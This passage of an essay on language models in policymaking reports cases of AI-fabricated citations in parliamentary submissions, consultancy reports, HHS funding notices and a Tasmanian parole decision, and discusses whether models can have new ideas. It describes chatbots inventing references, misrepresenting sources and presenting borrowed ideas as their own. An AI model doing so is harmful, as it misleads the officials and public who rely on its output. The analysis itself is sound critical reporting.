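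The participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader the right one, so the benefit would go to a reader who can look it up. Unlike most of the participants, the councillor could do this by telephoning the housing department.

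Hedging also has a drawback when it doesn't reflect how likely an answer is to be correct. In the experiment, each wording appeared about equally often for each question, regardless of the model's internal probability, and "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence in the answer. A developer who made a model hedge everything would therefore reduce trust in its correct answers too. Since human raters mark hedged answers down, the developer might also lose users to a competitor whose model sounds more confident.

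The first of these problems is clearest in the standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. It appears under every answer, so it cannot help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. It might lower their trust overall, but Shao notes that the effect of such small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. The 2026 persuasion paper also cites research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

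Sánchez argues for giving readers evidence instead of a confidence level. Each claim would carry a "receipt", a link to the passage that supports it, so that whoever signs a document could check the claim first. Readers could spot a reference that doesn't support its claim much faster than if they were given a link to a forty-page report. Sánchez has not tested whether receipts make answers more accurate, and they would protect only readers who look at them, which Ding's participants seldom did.

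## Fabricated evidence in government and parliamentary documents

If the councillor reads out the invented 11.4 per cent in the debate, a few dozen people hear it, and one of them may ask where it comes from. The same figure lasts longer in a written submission to a parliamentary inquiry. The committee's staff publish the submission on parliament's website, and the committee may quote the figure in its report, with a footnote to the submission instead of to Halvorsen and Pike. Officials can then cite the committee when they draft new rules for a minister to sign.

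The figure looks more reliable with each step, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The committee's footnote cites a real submission that does contain the figure, so it passes a check that the original reference would fail. Each reader can also reasonably assume that the previous one checked. A consultant's report enters at a later step, because a government has paid for it and usually publishes it. Most known cases cover only one or two of these steps.

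### Submissions to parliament

In 2023 James Guthrie, an emeritus professor of accounting at Macquarie University, used Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to research a submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into the big consulting firms. The trade site Consultancy.com.au describes two of the resulting claims, both about events that never happened, in *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023). One was that KPMG had been complicit in underpaying staff at the 7-Eleven chain, and that several of its partners had resigned over it. The other was that Deloitte had advised National Australia Bank on a scheme to defraud customers.

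KPMG complained, and Guthrie admitted in a letter to the Senate that he had used Bard. The four academics behind the submission "unreservedly apologised", according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*. Parliamentary privilege protects published submissions from defamation suits, so the firms had little recourse except to complain. They were well placed to do so because a large company knows whether its partners have resigned over a scandal. Nobody is as well placed to object when a submission cites an invented study of rented homes.

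Richard Colbeck, an Australian senator, told a Senate hearing about what may be the same episode. He said a joint committee had received a submission written with AI that turned out to contain false information. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that parliament had already put the submission online and had to withdraw it. Colbeck said committee secretariats had limited capacity to check what they receive, and he hoped to find a fact-checking tool.

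That capacity matters more as submissions become easier to write. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against wind and solar farms, has admitted using AI to help write more than 100 submissions to councils and to state and federal governments since August 2024. Glasswings' *Anti-renewables group uses AI in government inquiry submissions* (2025), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that some of them contained made-up references. The admission came about fourteen months after that date, so the group averaged roughly seven submissions a month.

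Some of its references were to real work. The Guardian asked two of the academics cited in the group's latest Senate submission whether it had represented them fairly. Naomi Oreskes, a historian who wrote a well-known book on climate denial, replied that "the passage cites my work in a way that is 100% misleading". A secretariat that looked up the title would have found it, so only someone who knew what Oreskes had written, or who asked her, could have caught the fault.

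One committee did notice fabricated material, perhaps because misinformation was its subject. In 2025 the Senate set up an inquiry into false information about climate and energy, which took 247 written submissions and held 11 days of hearings. The news site Drilled reports that the committee's chair, Peter Whish-Wilson, thought campaign groups had targeted the inquiry. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports the committee's finding that people had used AI to generate fake content in some of the submissions. The committee's report included this material as an example of the problem it was investigating.

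Other committees have been less alert. In September 2026 the Guardian's Australian edition reported that at least 39 submissions to Australian inquiries contained references that appear to be invented, and that committees had cited some of these submissions in their reports. In Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), the news agency Agence Science-Presse relays a warning that members of parliament could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist. The risk is real, but a committee that cites a submission has not necessarily relied on its invented references. It may have quoted only the submitter's opinion or account of local conditions.

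### Reports that governments pay for

Deloitte, a victim in the Bard case, produced reports with similar faults two years later. Australia's employment department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. That book and several other works in the reference list did not exist. The review also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

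Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and disclosed in it that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did not say whether the tool had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Rudge was struck that the firm had often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. If so, the references were mainly for show. The recommendations could still be right, because a review of a computer system depends mostly on examining the system. But the department had paid for a document whose footnotes misrepresented how the firm had reached its conclusions and, in the case of the judgment, misstated the law.

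Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador, for which the province paid nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news site, reported in November 2025 that at least four of the plan's references were false. Some were cited to support claims about whether financial incentives are a cost-effective way to recruit nurses to rural areas. Martha MacLeod, a nursing researcher whom the plan credited with one of these papers, told the site that her team had never carried out a cost-effectiveness analysis.

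This was worse than a garbled title because a province deciding how much to offer nurses needs to know whether the money works, and anyone relying on the false reference would believe that a respected team had found out. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the plan. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation, ran an A$3.48 million trial of age-verification technology for the Australian government. Communications minister Anika Wells presented the trial in 2025 in support of the ban on social media for children under 16. A year later, a submission to a Senate inquiry pointed out at least two references in the trial's report that looked like AI hallucinations. The Guardian then found six faulty references in the same part of the report, according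 to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). Some had identifiers that led to no article or to a different one, and others combined an author, journal and year that did not belong together.

The organisation's spokesperson first denied any use of AI, but later conceded that staff had used it to rework and shorten some paragraphs. The spokesperson still denied that AI had produced any references and said that staff had always checked them. A model can introduce errors into references when it shortens a paragraph, so the admitted use could explain the errors, but nobody outside the organisation can tell whether it did.

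The six references also had little bearing on the main results. Most of the report describes tests of existing products, and the faults are in a single chapter on emerging methods. Parliament passed the ban in November 2024, well before the report was published, so the report cannot have influenced that decision. It could still have influenced how the government put the ban into effect from December 2025.

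### Seven footnotes for "body literacy"

The best-documented American case concerns the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs. Congress gave it $101 million for 2026. Recipients of about three-quarters of the money, known as Tier 1, must use it to replicate programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The rest, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new approaches, which can move up to Tier 1 if they prove effective.

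On 23 June 2026 HHS published new funding notices for both tiers. Among other changes, they required recipients to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. HHS claimed that girls taught this are much more likely to remain abstinent than their "body-illiterate peers". Three days later it ended nearly all the existing grants, citing the same priorities. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that HHS cancelled more than 50 programmes.

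Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued in July. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven references that HHS had given for body literacy and reported the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets them out:

| References | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| 2 | No such article in any journal |
| 3 | Real authors, but journals that never published the work. The authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, and those did not support the claims |
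| 2 | Not challenged |

One of the three similar articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, and HHS had cited it for the claim about abstinence. Correcting the journal names would therefore not have provided evidence for either point.

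Hennepin County presented these findings to the court on 15 July in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026). HHS replied nine days later but did not defend the sources, according to the county's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026). This is the opposing party's account, but the judge then described the references much as Talmor had.

In his ruling of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that HHS had "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI generated citations". Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* quotes the passage. Public Citizen's lawyers represented some of the plaintiffs, but Crosscheck reproduces the same sentence from page 46 of the opinion.

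The judge was inferring AI use from the pattern of errors, and HHS had not admitted it. The inference is strong for the two articles that do not exist, since people seldom make up whole papers by accident, but weaker for a wrong journal name. Crosscheck's own article credits the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. with a sentence that the plaintiffs' memorandum attributes to the Ninth Circuit. Crosscheck also overstates the problem when it says that five of the seven references "were not real", because three of them had real authors and close counterparts in print.

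Crosscheck mainly argues that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and HHS had none. Much evidence supports this. In the same notices, HHS acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". The plaintiffs' witnesses said that no programme centred on body literacy had ever been rigorously tested and proved effective, and according to the reply, HHS failed to refute them. Cooper observed that under earlier rules HHS would have struggled to fund such a programme from Tier 1.

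The references made the requirement look researched, but they would not have met the legal test even if all seven articles had been genuine. The law requires an evaluated programme that others can copy, and an article linking knowledge of the body to abstinence is not one.

This doesn't mean that anyone at HHS set out to deceive. An honest official who believed the claim about abstinence and was in a hurry might have written the sentence first and then asked a chatbot for sources. Models invent more references where the literature is thin, so a request for support is most likely to produce false references when no real support exists. The official would then have missed a useful warning, because a careful researcher who can't find any studies learns that the policy lacks evidence.

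HHS gave no references for some of its other new requirements, such as teaching young men how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect brain development. These unsupported claims attracted less attention than the false footnotes, although they give readers just as little evidence of whether the policy works.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from implementing the new policy until the court makes a final decision. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because he thought that question was probably for another court to decide. The case was still open in mid-September, when the parties were arguing over whether to hold back the programme's funds (Georgetown Law, 2026).

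The false references do not seem to have decided the outcome. Cooper accepted that the administration may choose its own approach to teenage pregnancy, and even whether to prevent it. He objected that HHS had imposed conditions that Congress did not intend and had failed to explain them. He also relied on evidence, which HHS had not rebutted, that teaching only abstinence generally doesn't work. In a separate lawsuit over family-planning grants, *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026) lists the features of his ruling that government lawyers considered important. It includes the cancelled grants, the strict test of alignment with the administration's priorities and the unacknowledged change of policy, but not the false references. The lawyers wanted to make the ruling look irrelevant to their case, but their list is consistent with the passages that Public Citizen quotes.

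HHS had faced a similar problem a year earlier. In May 2025 the White House published the "MAHA Report" on children's health, by a commission led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which cited studies that do not exist. Two of them supposedly linked a rise in drug advertising to more prescriptions for children. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, said that the errors were typical of generative AI but that he did not know whether anyone had used it. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and HHS removed the nonexistent studies, according to BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.'s MAHA Report*.

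HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* reports that the *Washington Post* also found references in the report that appeared to be AI-generated. Some of the web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind, which is stronger evidence than the style of the errors. The marker shows that a chatbot supplied the link, but not that it wrote the surrounding text.

In South Africa, one of the five countries or institutions in Bhattacharya's round-up, journalists found invented academic references in a draft national policy on AI. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in April 2026 and said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated references without checking them. The draft had been open for public comment, so outsiders could read the reference list while the policy could still be changed.

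### Case law for a parole condition

The clearest link between false references and a decision comes from a case about one person, Susan Neill-Fraser. A Tasmanian jury convicted her in 2010 of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell. She has always denied it, and her appeals have failed. She left prison on parole in October 2022. In December 2024 and May 2025, Tasmania's parole board imposed conditions that barred her from asserting her innocence through the media, social media, podcasts or other people. Her sentence had seven years left to run, and she risked spending them in prison if she broke the conditions, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026).

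The board's secretary had prepared a document that gave the legal reasons for the restriction and cited earlier court decisions that do not exist. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, challenged the restriction. On 15 September 2026 the state conceded before the Supreme Court of Tasmania that the conditions were invalid, and the court declared them invalid. According to the charity, the state accepted that the board had relied on authorities that were "likely AI-generated hallucinations". The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that the attorney-general, Guy Barnett, then asked the board to explain itself.

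One official wrote the document containing the false cases, and it went directly to a board with the power to act on it. No committee or department reviewed it first, and there was no period of public comment. The person affected found out only by going to court, by which time the conditions had restricted her speech for up to 21 months.

False precedents can also do more harm than a false statistic. A public body that wants to restrict someone's speech needs legal authority, and it can cite earlier decisions to show that courts have accepted similar restrictions. The invented cases made the board appear to be acting lawfully, whereas an invented study would have made its reasons look better informed. But the document was only part of the board's justification, and it is unclear from the concession whether the board would have imposed the same conditions without the document.

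### How far the cases can be generalised

Nearly all of these faults came to light because somebody had a reason to look, or happened to know the subject.

| Document | How the fault came to light | AI use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' submission on consulting firms | A firm it accused complained | Admitted | Apology to the Senate |
| Deloitte's welfare review | A legal academic read it | Admitted, but not as the cause of the errors | Part of the fee repaid, recommendations kept |
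| Deloitte's health staffing plan | A local news site investigated | Admitted for some references | Corrections promised, recommendations kept |
| Age-verification report | A submission to a Senate inquiry flagged it | Admitted for editing, denied for references | Ban remained in force |
| HHS funding notices | Opposing lawyers checked the footnotes | Inferred by the judge | Policy blocked, mostly on other grounds |
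| Tasmanian parole document | A legal challenge | Accepted by the state as likely | Conditions declared invalid |

Documents with determined opponents are therefore overrepresented among the known cases. An uncontroversial report on drainage could contain as many invented references as the HHS notices without anyone finding out. The faults that are easiest to prove are also overrepresented. A search can show within minutes that an article doesn't exist, but it took Oreskes herself to say that a submission had misused her work. On the research questions in Fan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 with web search misreported its sources far more often than it gave a faulty reference. If official documents follow a similar pattern, the scandals so far have mostly involved the less common problem of faulty references.

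It is also impossible to calculate a rate from these cases, because there is no count of the documents that were checked and found sound. The Guardian's 39 submissions would be 8 per cent of 500 but less than 1 per cent of 5,000. A single busy author could also account for a large part of such a total, as the hundred or so submissions from Rainforest Reserves Australia suggest. The number of reported cases will probably rise as more journalists and lawyers learn to check references, even if the documents get no worse.

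A fair comparison would also need to include the errors that people made before they had chatbots. Zhao and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI on scientific papers because they knew how many references had failed to match before ChatGPT. The government cases have no such baseline. Officials and consultants misquoted studies long before 2022, and some of the wrong journals and dates that people now blame on AI may come from ordinary carelessness.

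Better figures would not be hard to collect, because submissions to parliament are public. A researcher could take every submission to a few inquiries from before and after 2022, search for each reference, and check by hand those that the search fails to find. The hand check is essential because automatic checkers flag many genuine works. The 247 submissions to the climate inquiry would be a manageable start, although that inquiry was about misinformation and so is not typical.

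It is harder to establish whether false references change decisions, since a government may have decided before anyone wrote the footnotes. Australia's parliament passed the social media ban before the age-verification report came out, and HHS might well have required body literacy with no references at all. In such cases the fabrication misleads the public about the reasons for a policy without changing the policy. It could matter more where officials are undecided and want to know what works. Newfoundland and Labrador's plan for recruiting nurses looks like such a case, but finding out whether anyone there relied on the invented results would require the province's internal papers.

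## Whether learning from existing text rules out new ideas

Newfoundland and Labrador needed both ideas for recruiting nurses and evidence that those ideas would work. In step 4 of their argument, the critics claim that a language model can't supply new ideas because it has learned only from what people have already written.

The strongest argument that learning from existing text rules out new ideas is that a model's answer depends only on its corpus, the prompt and chance, so everything in the answer must come from the corpus or the prompt, or be a rearrangement of the two. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting what people usually write, and hardly anybody would have written a really new idea. On this view, models can at best reshuffle ideas that people have already had. Goedecke sets out a similar argument in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* in order to reject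 it.

The claim that models only repeat what they have read is false if taken literally, because such a model could not have invented Halvorsen and Pike. If each token in a 400-token answer has a probability of one half, the probability of that exact answer is about 1 in 10¹²⁰, so nearly every long answer is new text. But new wording can express an old idea, and the more serious claim is that models cannot produce new ideas.

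*Novel ideas and LLMs* makes it true by definition that language models can't produce new ideas. If a proposal counts as old because a model produced it, no proposal could refute the claim. A fair test needs a definition of "new" that doesn't depend on whether a model produced the idea.

### What "new" can mean

In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, separates "psychological" from "historical" creativity. A psychologically creative idea is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, such as a child's discovery of something that has been in textbooks for years. The Marginalian (2025) calls this personal creativity, and describes a historically creative idea as one that is completely new in human history.

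Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the whole world. In a policy debate, it often matters more whether an idea is new to the people it reaches, and an idea already known elsewhere can still be useful to a group that hasn't heard it.

| Sense of "new" | In the rent-cap debate |
|---|---|
| New to the person asking | The councillor learns that a cap can exempt new buildings |
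| New to the jurisdiction | The city copies another government's exemption |
| New combination of known measures | The city joins that exemption to a tax on empty homes |
| New to the world | Someone devises a way of regulating rents that nobody has described before |

In 2019 Oregon became the first American state to limit rent rises statewide. Its law capped them at 7 per cent a year plus inflation and exempted buildings less than fifteen years old. None of these parts was new. Cities had capped rents for decades, Los Angeles had left new buildings out of its controls since the late 1970s, and New Jersey had exempted them for up to thirty years since the 1980s. Oregon combined these parts and applied them to a whole state. California passed a similar law later that year, with a lower limit and the same fifteen-year exemption.

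Many reforms probably have a similar history. Governments have good reason to borrow existing schemes, because there is already some evidence of their effects. A model trained on text about Oregon could give the councillor the idea of the fifteen-year exemption without any originality.

Mathematicians have also found this kind of help useful. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, though the paper's author had not realised it. The solution was more than forty years old but new to the people who still listed the problem as open.

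### Recombination by people and by models

Boden also distinguished three ways of having a new idea, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes. Combinational creativity makes "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas". Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities under its existing rules, as a council does when it tries out different rent limits and exemption periods. Transformational creativity changes or drops a rule that defines the space. For instance, a council might stop regulating rents and instead give tenants the right to buy their building.

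*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that models could manage combination or exploration at most, because they rely on the distributions they learned from, and that the training methods of the time could not achieve transformation. Boden was more optimistic about computers in general, and held in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that AI can model all three forms and that creativity "isn't magical". Even under the 2023 view, models could produce ideas of the same kind as Oregon's law, which was itself a combination.

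The usual reply to the recombination argument is that people recombine too. Goedecke argues that people form ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, and that nobody can have an idea wholly separate from both. Since people do have new ideas, working from existing material doesn't rule them out.

Recombining existing ideas can produce new ones, but this doesn't show that language models are good at it. Two hundred known housing measures can form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. Nobody has tried most of these, and most would probably be useless, so the skill lies in choosing the useful ones. People can also draw on more than existing text. A councillor who has answered tenants' letters for ten years has material that no model has read, and can ask tenants for more.

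Models no longer learn only from existing text. In post-training, they also learn from their own successful attempts at problems, some of which may use methods that nobody had written down.

Goedecke considered whether models lacked new ideas because they couldn't carry out experiments. Goedecke saw mathematics as the strongest counterexample, because it needs no laboratory and Goedecke knew of no interesting mathematical results from language models at the time. Mathematics was a sensible test, and language models have since produced interesting results in it.

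### Mathematics in 2026

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős used a carefully scaled grid to get about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant, and conjectured that nobody could do much better. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014.

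Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create more pairs at the same distance. It used established theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools applied to this problem.

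The disproof was new, even though it recombined existing ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who verified the proof, thought the model had been lucky to hit on a case where experts had overlooked a workable approach, but he guessed that such cases are not very rare.

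Two months later, Anthropic's Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. It held that if such a map can be reversed near every point, in a certain precise sense, then it can be reversed as a whole. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out Fable's map in three dimensions. The map meets the local condition but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed as a whole. For the local condition to hold, 1,329 coefficients had to cancel out, but a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients that can be adjusted. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map.

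On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, from about 4,000 that it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions among these at 63 per cent. One of the solutions proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which sounds like more than the reuse of a known tool.

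Other proofs in the release reuse known tools in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. The reply to the recombination argument is that mathematicians also reuse known techniques, and the results can still be creative.

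djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, some to AI systems alone and others to people with heavy AI assistance. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, for example, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the help of internal Claude models. As recently as mid-2025, the headline news had been models that did as well as the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nor are the models good only at finding exceptions, since Leech and colleagues count just 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results.

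The general premise behind step 4 is therefore false. Systems that learned largely from existing text have produced new proofs, and specialists found many of them surprising and valuable. Those proofs meet Boden's definition of historical creativity. But people had already stated these problems exactly, whereas a council that wants "affordable housing" first has to settle what it means by that.

### The role of a checker

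Mathematicians also have a quick and reliable way to reject bad ideas. Fortune (2026) reports that the Jacobian counterexample came out on a Sunday afternoon and that others had verified it by the next morning. Longer proofs take more work to check, but software such as Lean can check every step of a proof that someone has translated into its language. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs and 14 others needed repairs.

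Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed answer, though nobody yet knows a correct one. A model whose answers can be checked this way can fail most of the time and still be very useful. OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9 per cent of the problems it was given, but the failures wasted little more than computing time.

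Suppose a model suggests 100 schemes to a council for increasing the supply of rented homes, and five of them would work. A perfect checker would accept only those five. Given the same 100 schemes, a panel of experts that accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones would accept four good schemes and about 28 bad ones, so only about one in eight of the accepted schemes would work.

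Policy checks are usually more like the panel. A rent cap may take ten years to affect construction, since developers finish the projects they have already started. In the meantime interest rates, wages and migration change, and there is no identical city without a cap to compare against. Perfect measurement would not settle the matter either, because two councillors might agree that a cap saves existing tenants £50 a month and leaves 3 per cent fewer homes for newcomers, and still disagree about whether it has succeeded.

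Goedecke compares systems that depend on a checker to a random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes. The generator will produce new primes, but nobody would credit it with inventing them. Tao's calculation suggests that the Jacobian counterexample was not found by that kind of luck. The comparison still matters for policy, where a stream of untested proposals leaves most of the work to whoever has to sort them.

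The lack of a checker probably also affects training. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof but can't wait ten years to reward it for a rent cap that worked. They can ask people to rate its policy answers, but the raters judge how a proposal reads. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of progress in policy.

Some parts of a policy can be checked quickly. Software can calculate what a tax change would cost in its first year and who would pay, and a lawyer can say whether a council has the power to impose it. These checks can rule out bad proposals, but they can't show that a proposal that passes them will achieve its aim.

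The closest thing to a check on most policies is the experience of places that have tried them, and models can make that experience harder to find. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the unit distance proof, told Scientific American that AI tends to present every idea as its own. The proof did not credit very similar ideas that she and her colleagues had found in the literature. If a model presents the fifteen-year exemption as a new idea, the councillor may not think to ask what happened in Oregon.

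### Accuracy and breadth

Critics complain both that language models make things up and that they only repeat their training text. Theoretical work since 2024 suggests that eliminating either fault tends to worsen the other.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a learning algorithm. The adversary secretly chooses a "language", which here means any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the algorithm can consult. The adversary then reveals the strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen, without being told whether it is valid. They prove that a single algorithm, given any list of candidates, eventually stops producing invalid strings.

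But the algorithm succeeds by narrowing the range of strings it produces. Early on, the range is too broad and some strings are invalid, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later, the algorithm keeps narrowing the range to avoid invalid strings, and may end up producing strings from only a small part of the language. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

For example, suppose the valid strings are either all whole numbers, including negatives, or all those from some starting point upwards, and the algorithm has been given examples down to −5. If it produces only numbers from −5 upwards, it will never produce an invalid one, but it will miss infinitely many valid numbers if every whole number is valid. If it assumes that every whole number is valid, it will produce invalid ones when the real starting point is −5. Further examples, down to −50 or −500,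 leave it with the same choice.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show how general this is. Let *K* be the set of valid strings, *S* the examples seen so far and *G* everything the model can produce. Accuracy and full breadth then require:

- accuracy: *G* contains nothing outside *K*
- breadth: *G* contains everything in *K* that is not in *S*

Their definition of accuracy also bars the model from repeating its examples. They prove that a large class of models, including any that write one token at a time, cannot reliably achieve both, however many examples they see. The only exceptions are lists of candidates from which an algorithm could eventually identify the true language, and Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that few interesting lists are like that.

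The result changes if the model is also given examples of invalid strings, because accuracy and breadth are then compatible for any countable list of candidates. In the number example, learning that −6 is invalid settles the question. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can give real models this kind of information. For policy, the equivalent would be good records of failed policies. A model trained only on accounts of successful rent caps can't determine how far a council could tighten one before the cap did harm. Governments, however, have less reason to publicise their failures than their successes.

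Later work makes the conflict look less severe. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves that an algorithm can eventually avoid all errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that the more important strings appear promptly, and finds that breadth then requires some errors, though they can be rare. However, allowing more errors doesn't automatically increase breadth, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) leaves open when an algorithm can use a higher error rate to achieve more of it.

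These results concern idealised algorithms with unlimited examples, and "breadth" means covering the valid strings, not having good ideas. They still help separate the critics' two complaints. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out two trivial extremes. A model that memorises its examples makes few errors but has no breadth, while one that can output anything has complete breadth but no protection against error. A critic who says that models only repeat is describing something close to the memoriser. If the corpus were accurate, that model would be a dull source of proposals but an excellent source of facts, and it would never have produced Halvorsen and Pike.

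So the complaints can't both be true in their extreme forms, but milder versions can be true of the same system. The theory implies a limit on how well a model can combine accuracy and breadth, but a model can still do badly on both. For example, a model that gave every councillor the same false figure would be inaccurate and repetitive. More realistically, a model may invent details when asked about an obscure study and fall back on familiar suggestions when asked for a housing policy.

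Fabricated references, such as Halvorsen and Pike, and clichéd proposals may have a common cause. When the training text contains little guidance on a particular point, the model produces what usually appears in such places.

Originality and bad sourcing can also occur together. Moshkovitz found that the citations in the Unique Games proof were "often irrelevant and confusing", although the proof contained an idea she had never seen before. Lean could verify the proof without them. The councillor is more likely to face a familiar exemption supported by an invented evaluation, and has no equivalent of Lean to check it.

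### What the corpus leaves out

However well a model uses its training text, that text lacks some of the information a policy debate needs. The most obvious gap is recent events, such as last month's change in interest rates or a new court ruling on another city's rent cap. Search fills much of this gap, provided that somebody has published the information and the search finds it.

Search cannot find knowledge that nobody has written down. A housing officer may know which landlords would sell if rents were capped, or that half the flats in one district are empty because of a dispute over a sewer. In his essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Dan McQuillan calls for policy that values such "situated knowledge". He argues that listening to the people affected could have prevented two scandals over automated decisions, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments and the Dutch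 childcare benefits affair. In both, those people knew things about their own circumstances that the officials' systems did not take into account, though neither case involved a chatbot.

He also warns against replacing public consultation with simulated citizens. A model can write what a typical tenant might say about a rent cap, but it would draw on existing writing by and about tenants. It would therefore be least informative about those who seldom write or appear in print, and they are often the people a consultation most needs to reach.

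The training text also covers places and languages unevenly. English dominates the web, and a few large cities account for much of the writing on rent control. A town in Malawi that keeps its records in Chichewa may barely appear in the corpus. If its council asks for housing proposals, the model will probably offer schemes from New York or Berlin, with little to indicate how they would work where few tenants have written leases. Such a council could gain a lot from ideas new to its jurisdiction, but it also faces the greatest risk of receiving unsuitable proposals and fabricated evidence, since models invent more references where the literature is thin.

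The person asking can fill some of these gaps through the prompt. The councillor could paste in notes from a meeting where local landlords explained how they would respond to a cap. The model could then combine Oregon's exemption with facts that no corpus contains, and might produce a proposal that nobody has made before. This only works for knowledge the councillor already has, so if nobody has asked the landlords, the model still lacks their plans.

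## How machine-generated policy proposals compare with human ones

A few researchers have compared language models' policy proposals and choices with those of specialists. The councillor's housing proposals are an example, but most of the evidence concerns ideas for consumer products and scientific research, which are easier to collect and judge.

### Social security in China

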